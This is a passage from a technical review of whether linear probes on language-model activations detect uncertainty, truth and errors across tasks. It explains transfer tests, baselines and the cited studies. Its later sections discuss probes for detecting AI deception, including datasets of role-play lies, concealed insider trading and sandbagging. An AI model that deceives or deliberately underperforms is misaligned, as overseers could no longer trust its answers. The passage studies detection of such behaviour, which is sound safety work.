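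Small implementation details can also affect scores. Noël implemented a published method in 12 ways, all consistent with its description, varying details such as which layers to include, whether to ignore blank tokens, whether to shorten long prompts, and how to mark the ends of lines. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation in scores, more than any other component and far more than the differences between the models.

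Researchers should also use the training task to set any threshold, such as the score below which they will treat an answer as doubtful. Before they see the results, they should write down a pass mark that specifies how high the signal must score, on how many tasks and against which comparisons. Any particular figure is somewhat arbitrary, but fixing it in advance prevents a researcher who required 0.65 from later counting 0.56 as a success.

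### Leaving out whole tasks

A probe trained to read the signal on one task may rely on cues specific to that task. Training on several tasks can help, because a cue that predicts errors in one task may be useless in another, so the probe is less likely to rely on it. To test such a probe, researchers train it on all the tasks but one, test it on the task they left out, and repeat until each task has been left out once. Near-duplicate tasks, such as two trivia sets, have to be left out together.

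*Latent Undertow* (2026) applied this method to probes for malicious prompts, using 29 datasets and training on 28 at a time. Only seven of the datasets contained both malicious and harmless prompts. AUROC compares the two kinds, so it could not be calculated for the other 22. One-sided datasets are also a problem in training, because a probe can predict the label of every prompt in them by recognising the dataset. Each task should therefore include a reasonable number of both right and wrong answers.

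Researchers should compute the AUROC separately for each task and then average, because pooling examples from all the tasks can be misleading. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on one task and 10% of the time on another of equal size. A probe that scores every example in the easy task above every example in the hard one, but orders the examples within each task randomly, has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 even though its AUROC within each task is 0.5.

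Some researchers instead train on a single task and test on all the others. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026), for example, trains each probe for false statements on one dataset and tests it on the other five. This is a harder test, and it shows which tasks share a signal. Leaving out one task at a time better estimates how well a broadly trained probe will do on a new task.

Neuroscientists use the same logic in a measure called cross-condition generalisation performance. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) showed two monkeys one of four pictures on each trial, and the monkeys had to release a button or keep holding it. After every 50 to 70 trials, the rules switched without warning, reversing the correct action for every picture. The four pictures and two sets of rules made eight kinds of trial. The researchers recorded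 neural activity in three brain areas and trained linear classifiers to tell from it which rules were in force.

In the ordinary held-out test, the researchers trained and tested the classifier on separate trials of all eight kinds. In the cross-condition test, they trained it on three kinds of trial under each set of rules, tested it on the remaining two kinds, and averaged the results over every way of choosing them. For most of the first second after the picture appeared, a classifier for one prefrontal area was about 90% accurate on the ordinary test but at chance on the cross-condition test.

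This is possible because the activity of hundreds of neurons forms a space with hundreds of dimensions. A flat boundary in such a space can separate almost any four of eight randomly placed points from the other four. There are 35 ways to divide eight kinds of trial into two groups of four. Most have no obvious meaning, yet linear classifiers could learn nearly all of them. Language model activations have thousands of dimensions, so the same warning applies to probes.

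The study also provides some evidence that the harder test is more relevant to behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, the cross-condition scores for the rules were significantly lower in all three areas, by 0.07 to 0.11. The ordinary scores also fell, by 0.05 to 0.07, but not significantly, and they were so noisy that an equally large effect could have gone undetected. The monkeys had seen all eight kinds of trial many times, so the test conditions were new only to the classifier. Most transfer tests on language models have the same limitation, because the model may have seen many similar questions in training even if the probe has not.

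### Baselines and ceilings

Researchers should compare the probe's transfer score with that of a text-only classifier trained on the same source task and applied to the same test tasks. If the classifier transfers equally well, the probe's score is not evidence that it has found anything about the model.

Seo and colleagues subtract the score achievable from information about the question and treat the remainder as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This works only if the two kinds of information don't overlap, and they do. Models know more about famous people, so fame predicts errors partly because it predicts what the model knows. In the trivia experiment by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the text classifier outscored the probe, so the remainder would be negative, even though the probe transferred far better to simple sums. Reporting both scores is safer than subtracting one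 from the other.

The model's output probabilities are a stricter comparison, because they come from the model itself and need no training. A probe near the last layer could succeed just by detecting whether the model is about to strongly favour one answer. This is a realistic concern, because when Yax and colleagues trained models to predict their own accuracy, the learned confidence on unfamiliar topics often followed output consistency more closely than accuracy.

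Entropy needs rescaling when the number of options changes, because an even guess has higher entropy with ten options than with four. Yax and colleagues define output consistency as 1 − H/log M, where H is the entropy and M is the number of options. An even guess then scores 0 whatever the number of options, and putting all the probability on one option scores 1. The model in the earlier example, which puts 0.97 on one of four options, scores about 0.88.

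To check the procedure itself, researchers shuffle the "right" and "wrong" labels at random, retrain the probe and test it on new examples. Its AUROC should be close to 0.5. A higher score suggests a mistake, such as a question that appears in both the training and the test data. This check matters most when examples are scarce. *Intention Collapse* used only 200 items, with tens of thousands of numbers per item, so a probe could fit almost any set of labels. Scores with shuffled labels stayed near chance, but several probes trained on the real labels did much better on their training data than on new data, and the researchers interpreted the results cautiously.

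Shuffling does not detect surface cues, because it destroys them along with the signal. Noël also built directions that contained no information about whether a prompt was a test. These still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores for recognising tests, because the two groups of prompts differed so much in form. When the groups differ this much, the score to beat is well above 0.5. For a related problem, Bernardi and colleagues compared their results with a simulation that moved each kind of trial to a random place in the space of neural activity. This kept the kinds of trial easy to tell apart but removed the pattern connecting them.

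The last comparison is a ceiling, a probe trained directly on the target task with the same method and a similar number of examples. It is needed because some tasks are hard for any probe. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a set of yes/no questions and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. Two-thirds of its right answers then come from knowledge and the rest from luck. Even a probe that identified the guesses perfectly could not tell which of them were right, so its AUROC would be only 0.83.

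The ceiling leads to a simple measure, the share of signal retained:

share retained = (transfer AUROC − 0.5) / (ceiling AUROC − 0.5)

A probe that transfers perfectly scores 100%, and one that falls to chance scores 0%. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a similar measure for models trained to answer truthfully in some contexts and falsely in others. That measure replaces the chance score of 0.5 with the score of a probe trained on the false answers. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap between that score and the ceiling.

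The retained share is unreliable when the ceiling is low. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes for 25 reasoning tasks, the weakest of which had an AUROC of 0.52 on its own task. A transferred probe that scored 0.51 there would have retained 50% of a margin over chance of only 0.02. The ceiling also depends on the quality of the labels. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several automatic ways of marking answers with a human's judgement. A common word-overlap measure matched the human's judgement on 85% of answers in one trivia set but only 55% in a set of science questions, whereas a language model acting as judge matched it on 98% and 94%. With the word-overlap labels, a good signal could have appeared to fail on the science questions because the marking was poor.

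### A worked example

In this invented example, researchers train one probe on trivia, one on yes/no questions and one on arithmetic, then test each probe on all three tasks. Before the test, they decide that a transferred probe passes if it retains at least half of the signal and beats the model's output entropy by at least 0.05. The table shows the transfer matrix, with a row for each training task and a column for each test task, so the diagonal contains ordinary held-out scores.

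| Trained on | Trivia | Yes/no | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Yes/no | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

The three scores on the diagonal are excellent, but the other cells are less encouraging. Without them, a paper might conclude that the model has a clear internal signal of uncertainty. The trivia probe scores 0.71 on yes/no questions, and the ceiling is 0.86, the score of the probe trained on that task. The share retained is therefore (0.71 − 0.5) / (0.86 − 0.5) = 0.21 / 0.36, or 58%. On arithmetic it is 0.02 / 0.42, or 5%.

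The same calculation gives 60% for the yes/no probe on trivia and 12% on arithmetic. For the arithmetic probe, it gives 0% on trivia and −6% on yes/no questions. The natural interpretation so far is that the two factual tasks share part of a signal and that arithmetic has its own. The transfer from trivia to yes/no questions meets the first half of the pass mark.

Now suppose the researchers rank the model's answers to the yes/no questions by entropy alone, from low to high, and get an AUROC of 0.70. The transferred probe beats this by only 0.01, so it fails the second half of the pass mark. If the researchers use 0.70 instead of 0.5 as the floor, the probe trained on trivia retains (0.71 − 0.70) / (0.86 − 0.70), or about 6%, of the advantage that the probe trained on yes/no questions has over entropy.

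Even the 0.01 difference may be noise. With 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, an AUROC of about 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.016. The uncertainty in the difference is smaller if the probe and the entropy rank the answers similarly, but the researchers would have to check this.

How much the comparison counts against the probe depends on the original claim. The probe has failed on this task if it was supposed to detect errors that the output probabilities miss. If it was supposed to track uncertainty, agreement with entropy is roughly what one would expect and may even count in its favour, although the researchers could already measure uncertainty without it.

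The probe and the entropy could also each reach about 0.70 by getting different questions right, so similar scores don't prove that the two measures are the same. The researchers could take pairs of right and wrong answers with nearly equal entropy and check whether the probe still ranks the right one higher. They could also combine the two scores, using weights chosen on trivia, and check whether the combination does better on yes/no questions than entropy alone. They should calculate the entropy baseline for the other columns too, since it could be much weaker on trivia or arithmetic.

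With larger collections of tasks, it helps to group the cells. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* sorts its 25 tasks by type of reasoning and averages same-type and different-type pairs separately. Srey and colleagues separate transfer between datasets with the same answer format from transfer between formats. A single average over all the cells would hide any differences between these groups. In the invented matrix, the six transfer scores average 0.58, which describes neither the factual tasks nor arithmetic very well.

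### Ranking, calibration and scores below chance

Because AUROC measures only ranking, a signal can pass a transfer test and still be useless with a fixed threshold. If every score is 0.4 higher on yes/no questions than on trivia, a threshold set on trivia will catch almost nothing. A signal can also fail at a fixed threshold but still rank items better than chance. Devbunova's percentages came from a fixed threshold, so the first probe might have ranked conversational test items slightly above ordinary requests even though it classified neither as tests.

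To measure calibration, Srey and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by predicted probability, then compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of answers that were right. They found that the signals that ranked answers best were not always the best calibrated, including under transfer. A study that reports only ranking or only calibration may therefore mislead readers about how useful a signal would be.

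Poor calibration on a new question format doesn't by itself show that the state is unstable, because the chance of guessing correctly also depends on the format. Let k be the chance that a model knows the answer to a question, and suppose it guesses evenly among M options when it does not. Its chance of being right is k + (1 − k)/M. With k = 0.5, this is 0.75 on a yes/no question and 0.625 with four options, but only about 0.5 on an open question, where a lucky guess is unlikely. A probe that tracked k perfectly on open trivia would therefore predict 50% accuracy on the yes/no questions, when the true figure is 75%. Researchers can correct for the number of options, or adjust the predicted probabilities using a few examples from the new task. If they use examples from the new task, they should say that this part of the test no longer measures transfer without adjustment.

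A score below 0.5 should stay below 0.5 in the report. Reversing the sign would turn an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70, but it requires the labels of the test task, and the original claim was that the same signal would work without them. Averages need care here as well. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tasks average 0.5, although the probe is strongly related to the labels in both. On the other hand, the 0.48 in the invented matrix is probably not a reversal. With 1,000 examples, it is only about one standard error below chance. (A later section considers real reversals and what causes them.)

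### Counting tasks, not examples

For a claim that a signal works on tasks in general, the sample size is the number of tasks, not the number of questions. Thousands of questions from three tasks reveal little about how much the signal's performance varies between tasks, just as measuring three people a thousand times each would reveal little about how much people vary.

An interval that treats the tasks as a sample can be much wider than one based on questions. In the invented example, the trivia probe had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.52 on its two new tasks, an average of 0.615. If each task has 1,000 questions, half of them answered correctly, an interval based on questions runs from about 0.59 to 0.64. This excludes chance, but it covers only what would happen with more questions from the same two tasks. An interval that treats the two tasks as a sample extends 1.2 in either direction, which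 is wider than the whole range of possible AUROCs. Two tasks are too few to estimate how the probe would do on a third. With ten tasks that varied as much, the interval would extend about 0.10 in either direction.

Researchers often calculate such intervals with the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing a new sample from their data, with replacement, and recalculating the result. In a transfer test, they should draw whole tasks. Srey and colleagues do this by resampling the target datasets within each answer format to estimate the uncertainty in their rankings of methods, but the estimates are rough because two of the three formats have only two datasets. Any group of similar examples should also be resampled as a whole. Choo and colleagues wrote eight requests for each scenario and resampled whole scenarios, because requests about the same hotel booking are not independent.

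The six transfer scores in the invented example's matrix are not independent, because every task appears in both a row and a column. If the trivia questions are unusual, that will affect four of the six scores. To compute a confidence interval, researchers should therefore resample tasks instead of cells, but three tasks give only ten different combinations, so the interval is hardly worth reporting. It is better to report every cell and avoid general conclusions.

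Prompts can also be the unit to count when judging how general a direction is. Noël calculated directions by subtracting the average activation for prompts that present a task as ordinary use from the average for prompts that present it as a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same tasks with every pair. Two directions calculated from the same pair but different halves of the tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles). Directions from different pairs had a cosine of only about 0.37. Adding tasks would have made the estimate for one pair more precise without making the direction more general.

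The choice of prompts also determined the conclusion. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the pair of prompts. With one pair, Noël estimated the reliability of comparisons between the models at 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. An unlimited number of test items would raise it to 0.021, while an unlimited number of prompts would raise it to 0.541. These figures depend on the 36 pairs Noël chose to write, and four models from one family may not differ much, which would make reliability low under any method. Still, the gap between 0.021 and 0.541 is a strong reason to add prompts before adding items.

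The tasks must also differ in the ways that the claim covers. Ten trivia datasets may give a narrow interval for trivia but almost no evidence about arithmetic.

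## Do uncertainty signals read from a language model carry over to new tasks?

Uncertainty signals often carry over when the new task resembles the old one, and much less when it doesn't. An early study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024), found that error detectors trained on one dataset transferred poorly to others. Later studies have measured how much of the signal carries over and which design choices help. Some have also compared probes with the model's output probabilities, which are surprisingly hard to outperform.

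### From trivia to other questions

The trivia probe built by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues is one of the more encouraging cases. Besides sums and word problems, they tested it on three sets of factual questions: which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic event. Across the six models, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 for cities, 0.68 to 0.83 for birth years and 0.59 to 0.77 for medals. On these three sets and the simple sums, the probe beat both the text classifier and the model's stated confidence in 22 of 24 comparisons.

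On the word problems in GSM8K, however, it scored only 0.50–0.60 in all six models. About 160 trivia questions were enough for good transfer to the factual sets, but the GSM8K score stayed near chance even with almost 50,000. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well on held-out problems, so the activations contained relevant information, and the direction learned from trivia was evidently the wrong one for word problems.

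The choice of training set also mattered. Directions learned from the narrower factual sets transferred well in some cases and badly in others, and most were nearly at right angles to one another. The direction learned from trivia transferred best overall, probably because few surface cues work across such varied questions. Neither baseline used output probabilities, so these results do not show whether the probe found any information that those probabilities lack.

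### Different directions for different tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested three models on seven datasets in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions transferred to one another, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer. A probe applied before the answer, like the trivia probe, comes too early to reflect the model's working. The probes in this study used activations from the end of the answer, so timing alone can't explain the failure on mathematics.

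Most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5, but the directions for the two most similar datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine above 0.7. Pairs with more similar directions also lost less performance in transfer (r = 0.59). Azizian and colleagues treat the difference in direction as the cause of the loss, but this correlation leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. "Orthogonal" is also a strong word for these results. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even a cosine of 0.3 would suggest that the probes share something.

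Transfer can also succeed when directions are nearly orthogonal. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) calculated directions for choosing the right answer from a list of candidates. In two small models, the cosines between the directions for school science, biology and common misconceptions were below 0.15. Even so, the science direction beat the model's output probabilities by 6–20 percentage points on related school subjects, though it failed on misconceptions.

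If a probe trained on one task learns the wrong direction, training on several might help. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks at a time and tested it on the seventh, but it still did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. They then gave the other tasks' directions an advantage. They considered every direction of the form

w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₆w₆

where w₁ to w₆ are the directions learned on the six other tasks, and used labels from the seventh task to choose the weights α. Even the best combination fell short. The missing part of the signal was therefore not available from any mixture of the other six directions, however well weighted.

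A probe trained on all seven tasks came close to the task-specific probes. So one direction can work for many tasks if the training data include them all, but that is a held-out result.

### Which inputs lose least

Probes can use inputs other than activations. Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of input in five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Their seven datasets had three answer formats: short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes/no (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC). They trained a linear probe on each dataset for each kind of input, then tested it on held-out examples from that dataset, other datasets with the same format, and datasets with a different format.

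Some inputs were activations from one or more layers. Others came from attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each position in the text draws on earlier ones. The lookback ratio, for example, compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. A third group came from the output probabilities, and a fourth measured dispersion, or how much the activation changes between layers. One measure of dispersion is circular variance:

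1 − ‖(1/n) Σ hₗ/‖hₗ‖‖

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and n is the number of activations being compared. The formula scales every activation to length one and averages them. If they all point the same way, the average also has length one and the circular variance is 0. The remaining inputs combined several measures. "Internal variance" consists of three numbers: circular variance, another measure of dispersion, and the entropy of the output.

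The table shows average AUROCs for some of the inputs. The held-out scores are averages over all five models, while the transfer scores are for Qwen-3-8B alone, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Input to the probe | Held-out | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Activation at last layer and token | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
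| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Highest token probability | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Entropy | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Activations do best on held-out examples because their thousands of numbers encode the subject, wording and layout of a question as well as anything related to confidence. A probe can use whatever correlates with errors in the training data, but many of those correlations disappear or reverse when the format changes. Internal variance is only three numbers, which can't encode much about subject or layout, so a probe using it has fewer of these correlations to learn and then lose. The lookback ratio transferred well within a format but hardly at all between formats, presumably because attention to the prompt depends heavily on the prompt's layout.

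The case for simpler inputs is weaker than the internal variance row suggests. The ten highest probabilities did worse than averaged activations in both transfer tests, so an input with fewer numbers does not always transfer better. Srey and colleagues also adapted internal variance from their own earlier method. When they repeated the transfer tests with Gemma-3-12B, activations and attention again lost much of their lead, but the ranking of the individual inputs changed considerably.

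Linear probes that take a single number x as input have a further problem. They compute wx + b, and only the sign of w affects the ranking. If high entropy goes with errors in one dataset and with right answers in another, a probe trained on the first will have the wrong sign for the second and score below 0.5 there. Unstable signs can also raise scores. The second measure of dispersion scored 0.53 on held-out examples and 0.66 on different formats, and Srey and colleagues attribute the increase to unstable signs, not to a real benefit from the shift.

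### The untrained alternative

In the table, the highest token probability looks like a poor signal. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about output probabilities in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained over 2,000 probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and compared them with the probability the model gives to its whole answer.

Their measure was the prediction-rejection ratio. It imagines discarding answers one at a time, starting with those the signal marks as most doubtful, and tracks the average quality of the rest. If A is the area under the resulting curve, the ratio is

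(A for the signal − A for random order) / (A for perfect order − A for random order)

A perfect signal scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a signal that tends to discard the better answers scores below 0. These scores are therefore not comparable with AUROCs.

The table gives the results for Llama on three datasets with short answers. The training set always had 1,800 examples, and only their source changed. The probes were small four-layer neural networks.

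| Source of the training examples | Probe on middle layer | Probe on last layer | Answer probability (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets of mixed types | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One dataset of medical questions | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe beat the answer probability only when it was trained on the dataset it was tested on, and for Gemma it scored lower even then (0.58 against 0.64). Stacey and colleagues tested previously published methods on short answers. Only one of these methods beat the answer probability in any transfer test, by 0.02 for one model, and it already included the answer probability in its calculation.

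The scores do not fall steadily from row to row, which suggests that variety in the training data matters as well as distance from the test. Training on three summarisation datasets worked better than training on one dataset of medical questions, even though the test also consisted of questions. Some individual scores are noisy because the main results come from a single training run. In one test, a last-layer probe scored −0.33 in that run but averaged −0.02 over five runs.

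Several differences could explain the disagreement with Srey and colleagues. They averaged the highest probability at each token of the answer, and many of their answers began with a fixed phrase such as "Answer:", which the model would predict with near certainty however uncertain the rest of the answer was. Stacey and colleagues used the probability of the whole answer, on datasets where answers averaged about two words. "Output probability" therefore covers several baselines, and a probe that outperforms a weak one may still do worse than a stronger one.

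Differences in how studies test transfer help explain why published claims conflict. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier studies of uncertainty probes and found no two that used the same combination of transfer datasets. Of these studies, 54% tested only one type of shift, and 46% had no strong untrained baseline.

### Layers, tokens and probe size

The choice of layer to probe can have little effect on held-out scores but a large effect on transfer. Stacey and colleagues averaged results for both models over two datasets with short answers and one with long answers. On held-out examples, probes on the middle layer scored 0.58 and those on the last layer 0.52. When trained only on a different kind of task, they scored 0.25 and −0.05 respectively. The middle layers had the advantage in five of six models, while later layers did better in a small Qwen model. A likely reason for the middle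 layers' advantage is that the last layers prepare the next token, so their activations depend more on the exact form of the answer.

Averaging activations over all the answer's tokens had a similar benefit. The average scored 0.58 on held-out examples, against 0.57 for the last token. On a different kind of task, the average scored 0.25 and the last token 0.09. Even a token picked at random from the answer scored 0.20 on that task, although it did much worse on held-out examples. The last token may carry a lot of information about how an answer ends, which is useful only if answers in the new task end the same way.

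Averaging doesn't always work better when answers are longer. Srey and colleagues asked two of their models to write one sentence of reasoning before a multiple-choice answer. Compared with answering directly, the models were no less accurate, but the probes were generally worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The extra sentence may have diluted the useful activations. But when the researchers averaged over only the reasoning or only the final answer, results improved for some inputs and worsened for others, so dilution can't be the whole explanation.

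The two studies disagree on whether the size of the probe affects transfer. Srey and colleagues found that small neural networks improved results from some weak inputs on held-out examples but generally transferred worse than linear probes. A network can also learn combinations of cues, and combinations specific to one dataset are unlikely to hold in another. Stacey and colleagues found that size made little difference. On a different kind of task, networks with two to five layers scored 0.21–0.25, and a linear probe trained by gradual adjustment scored 0.26.

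Linear probes did badly in the second study only when the researchers solved for the best weights exactly, and the score then fell to 0.05. With 1,800 examples and roughly 4,000 weights, an exact solution can fit every training example perfectly, including the noise. How tightly training restricts the probe may therefore matter more than the probe's size. Neither study gives reason to expect a more complex probe to transfer better.

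### Combining probabilities with activations

If activations are more informative close to the training data and probabilities are more reliable further from it, a probe could use both. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, added four or five numbers based on probability and entropy to the 4,096 numbers in an activation. They tested the combination on six datasets with two older models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

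Combining probabilities with activations improved AUROC in 32 of 36 transfer tests. Some gains were large, such as the rise from 0.67 to 0.78 on trivia for a Llama-2 probe trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. All four losses involved Llama-2 and SWAG, a dataset in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a situation. Ha and Vo compared the combination only with activations, so the probabilities might have done just as well on their own.

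Ha and Vo traced some of the failures to how much weight the probe gave each input. For most datasets the probability features were the most influential, but for Llama-2 on SWAG they ranked below many of the activation features. The probe learns these weights from the training task, which can't show which inputs will still work on other tasks. When they kept only the 300 activation features most correlated with correctness, adding the probabilities often helped more, but not consistently.

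Stacey and colleagues instead set the weights by a fixed rule. They measured how far each new example lay from the training data and converted this distance into a rank R, from near 0 for the closest to near 1 for the furthest. The answer probability got a weight of R + 0.5 when R was at most 0.5, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The probe got the remaining weight, so it contributed nothing for examples further out than the typical training example.

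On short answers from Llama, this rule scored 0.66 when trained on the same dataset and 0.61 when trained on nine others, compared with 0.57 for the answer probability. The rule is useful in practice, but on distant tasks it ignores the probe and uses only the answer probability, which is why it scored exactly 0.57 in the other three transfer tests.

### Long, open-ended text

Long answers are harder because a single answer can contain both true and false statements. Srey and colleagues had three models write texts on 500 people, places, events and other subjects. They used one language model to split the texts into individual claims and another to label each claim true or false. They trained probes on all seven short benchmarks together and applied them to the claims without further training.

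For Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, the best of these probes had average AUROCs of 0.69, 0.61 and 0.66 over eight subject areas. Entropy, which needs no training, scored 0.68, 0.61 and 0.66. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because the best one for each model was chosen after the results were known. Results also varied between subjects, with one Qwen probe scoring 0.80 on films and 0.62 on events. Probes using only the last activation averaged only 0.55–0.59.

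In a follow-up experiment, Srey and colleagues had a different model, Qwen-3-4B, process claims written by Qwen-3-8B, and applied an internal variance probe to the smaller model. The probe scored 0.69, against 0.68 for the same kind of probe on Qwen-3-8B itself. For claims written by Gemma, the outside model also did better, with 0.63 against 0.59, but when Gemma processed Qwen's claims, the score was only 0.64. If another model's internals predict errors equally well, the probe may be measuring how plausible a claim is to any model trained on similar text, rather than the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

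Stacey and colleagues scored whole answers instead of single claims, and their probes were close to chance on long answers in every transfer test. The middle-layer probe for Llama scored 0.32 when trained and tested on the same datasets, but between 0.03 and 0.12 in the transfer tests. Some of this drop may come from the marking, which used an automatic score of factual consistency that agreed only weakly with human preferences on long summaries. When a language model marked both the training and the test answers on one set of medical research questions, the probe scored 0.69 on held-out examples and 0.46 after training only on summarisation. But under the original marking the same probe scored −0.08 on held-out examples, so it is hard to say which result better reflects whether the answers were true.

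### The shifts that cost most

Performance drops relatively little when a probe is applied to a new dataset with the same format and similar demands, as the fall from 0.83 to 0.80 for averaged activations suggests. It drops far more when the new dataset requires a different kind of thinking, even if the format stays the same. Ha and Vo's results show this most clearly because they kept multiple-choice and short-answer datasets separate. The table uses their AUROCs for activations alone to calculate the share of signal retained, relative to a probe trained on the target dataset.

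| Trained on | Tested on | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (factual, multiple choice) | RACE (reading comprehension) | 70% | 81% |
| MMLU | SWAG (common sense) | 17% | 49% |
| TriviaQA (factual, short answer) | SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 78% | 88% |
| TriviaQA | Winogrande (common sense) | 18% | 23% |

Probes trained on factual questions kept most of their signal on reading comprehension but lost at least half of it on common-sense questions. Broad categories such as "mathematics" don't reliably predict the size of the loss. The trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues scored 0.78–0.86 on simple sums but failed on word problems. A model may recall that 5 plus 2 is 7 much as it recalls a capital city, whereas a word problem takes several steps.

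The loss caused by a new answer format is harder to determine. In the experiments by Srey and colleagues, the score for averaged activations fell to 0.64 between formats, but the questions changed too. Most of the short-answer questions tested factual knowledge, while several of the yes/no and multiple-choice datasets required reading a passage or reasoning about everyday situations. Some of the drop could therefore come from the different kind of thinking required, not the new format.

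## What does a failed transfer show?

A probe may fail on a new task because the model has no general signal, or because the probe missed a signal that exists. Only the first would be evidence against a stable internal state. To reach that conclusion, researchers need to rule out three other explanations, each of which predicts a different result in a follow-up test.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
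|---|---|
| The probe learned a surface cue | Its ranking reverses where the cue goes with the opposite label |
| The probe used the wrong layer or the wrong instructions | The same training examples give a probe that transfers at another layer or with another prompt |
| The probe mixed general and task-specific directions | Training on several tasks gives a probe that works on a task left out of training |
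| The model has no general signal | A probe trained on the new task works there, but no probe trained on other tasks does |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same probe. If the ceiling for the new task is close to chance, that is enough to explain the failure.

Most work on diagnosing failed transfer concerns truth and deception, but the same reasoning applies to uncertainty. This work began in 2023, when Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that probes trained on one set of true and false statements generalised to others. Later studies found many exceptions.

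### Rankings that reverse

The truth probes of Poulis and colleagues ranked negated statements backwards at layers 4 to 10, and a little algebra shows why their training data could not prevent this. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the probe's score is

score = aτ + bτp

Here a measures how strongly the score depends on whether the statement is true, regardless of wording. The product τp is +1 whenever the city is in the country named, so b measures how strongly the score depends on the city being there. In the training data p is always +1, so the score is (a + b)τ, and a and b can't be estimated separately. On negated statements the score is (a − b)τ, so false statements score higher than true ones whenever b is larger than a.

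Poulis and colleagues looked for both patterns in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the pattern that flips with negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the pattern that ignores negation explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the pattern that ignores negation explained more than the other. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) had also found both patterns, but had studied only layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-part structure is a temporary stage in the model's processing. So the reversed probes had learned a surface cue because they came from layers where that cue was stronger than the signal for truth.

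Probes for deception can reverse too, though the cause is less clear. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that linear probes separated honest from deceptive responses by Llama 3.3 70B with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. In August 2026, a researcher tried a similar method on five smaller open models (1 to 9 billion parameters), using three of Apollo's datasets. These contain role-play in which a character may lie, conversations in which a model may conceal insider trading, and multiple-choice answers in which a model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

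The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 across 30 transfers to a different dataset. In all five models, probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging. This is a consistent reversal that chance cannot explain, since the standard errors were at most 0.016. The other 25 transfers averaged about 0.52.

The role-play data is free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging dataset, probes scored 0.99 or higher even in the smallest model, which suggests some easy cue separates the honest answers from the deceptive ones. A probe that had learned a related cue from role-play could score the honest answers as more deceptive, but the experiment did not identify such a cue.

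Another limit is that Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses, and the small models only processed them. A small model that processes another model's lie is not itself lying, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model's own deception has a stable signal. The experiment also did not include the 70B model, and the role-play dataset had only 84 honest dialogues.

Poor transfer also occurs with other datasets. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues (2025) tested probes for eight kinds of model behaviour. The performance of deception probes fell the most when the domain changed.

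The layer may have contributed to the reversal. The August test used activations from a little over a quarter of the way through each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is about layer 9, and the transfer scored 0.157. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried the same transfer in the same model at layer 15 and got 0.606. They chose layer 15 because earlier work had found the best transfer there. These were separate experiments, so the layer may not be the only difference, but the score is clearly not a fixed property of the model.

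### Layers, difficulty and instructions

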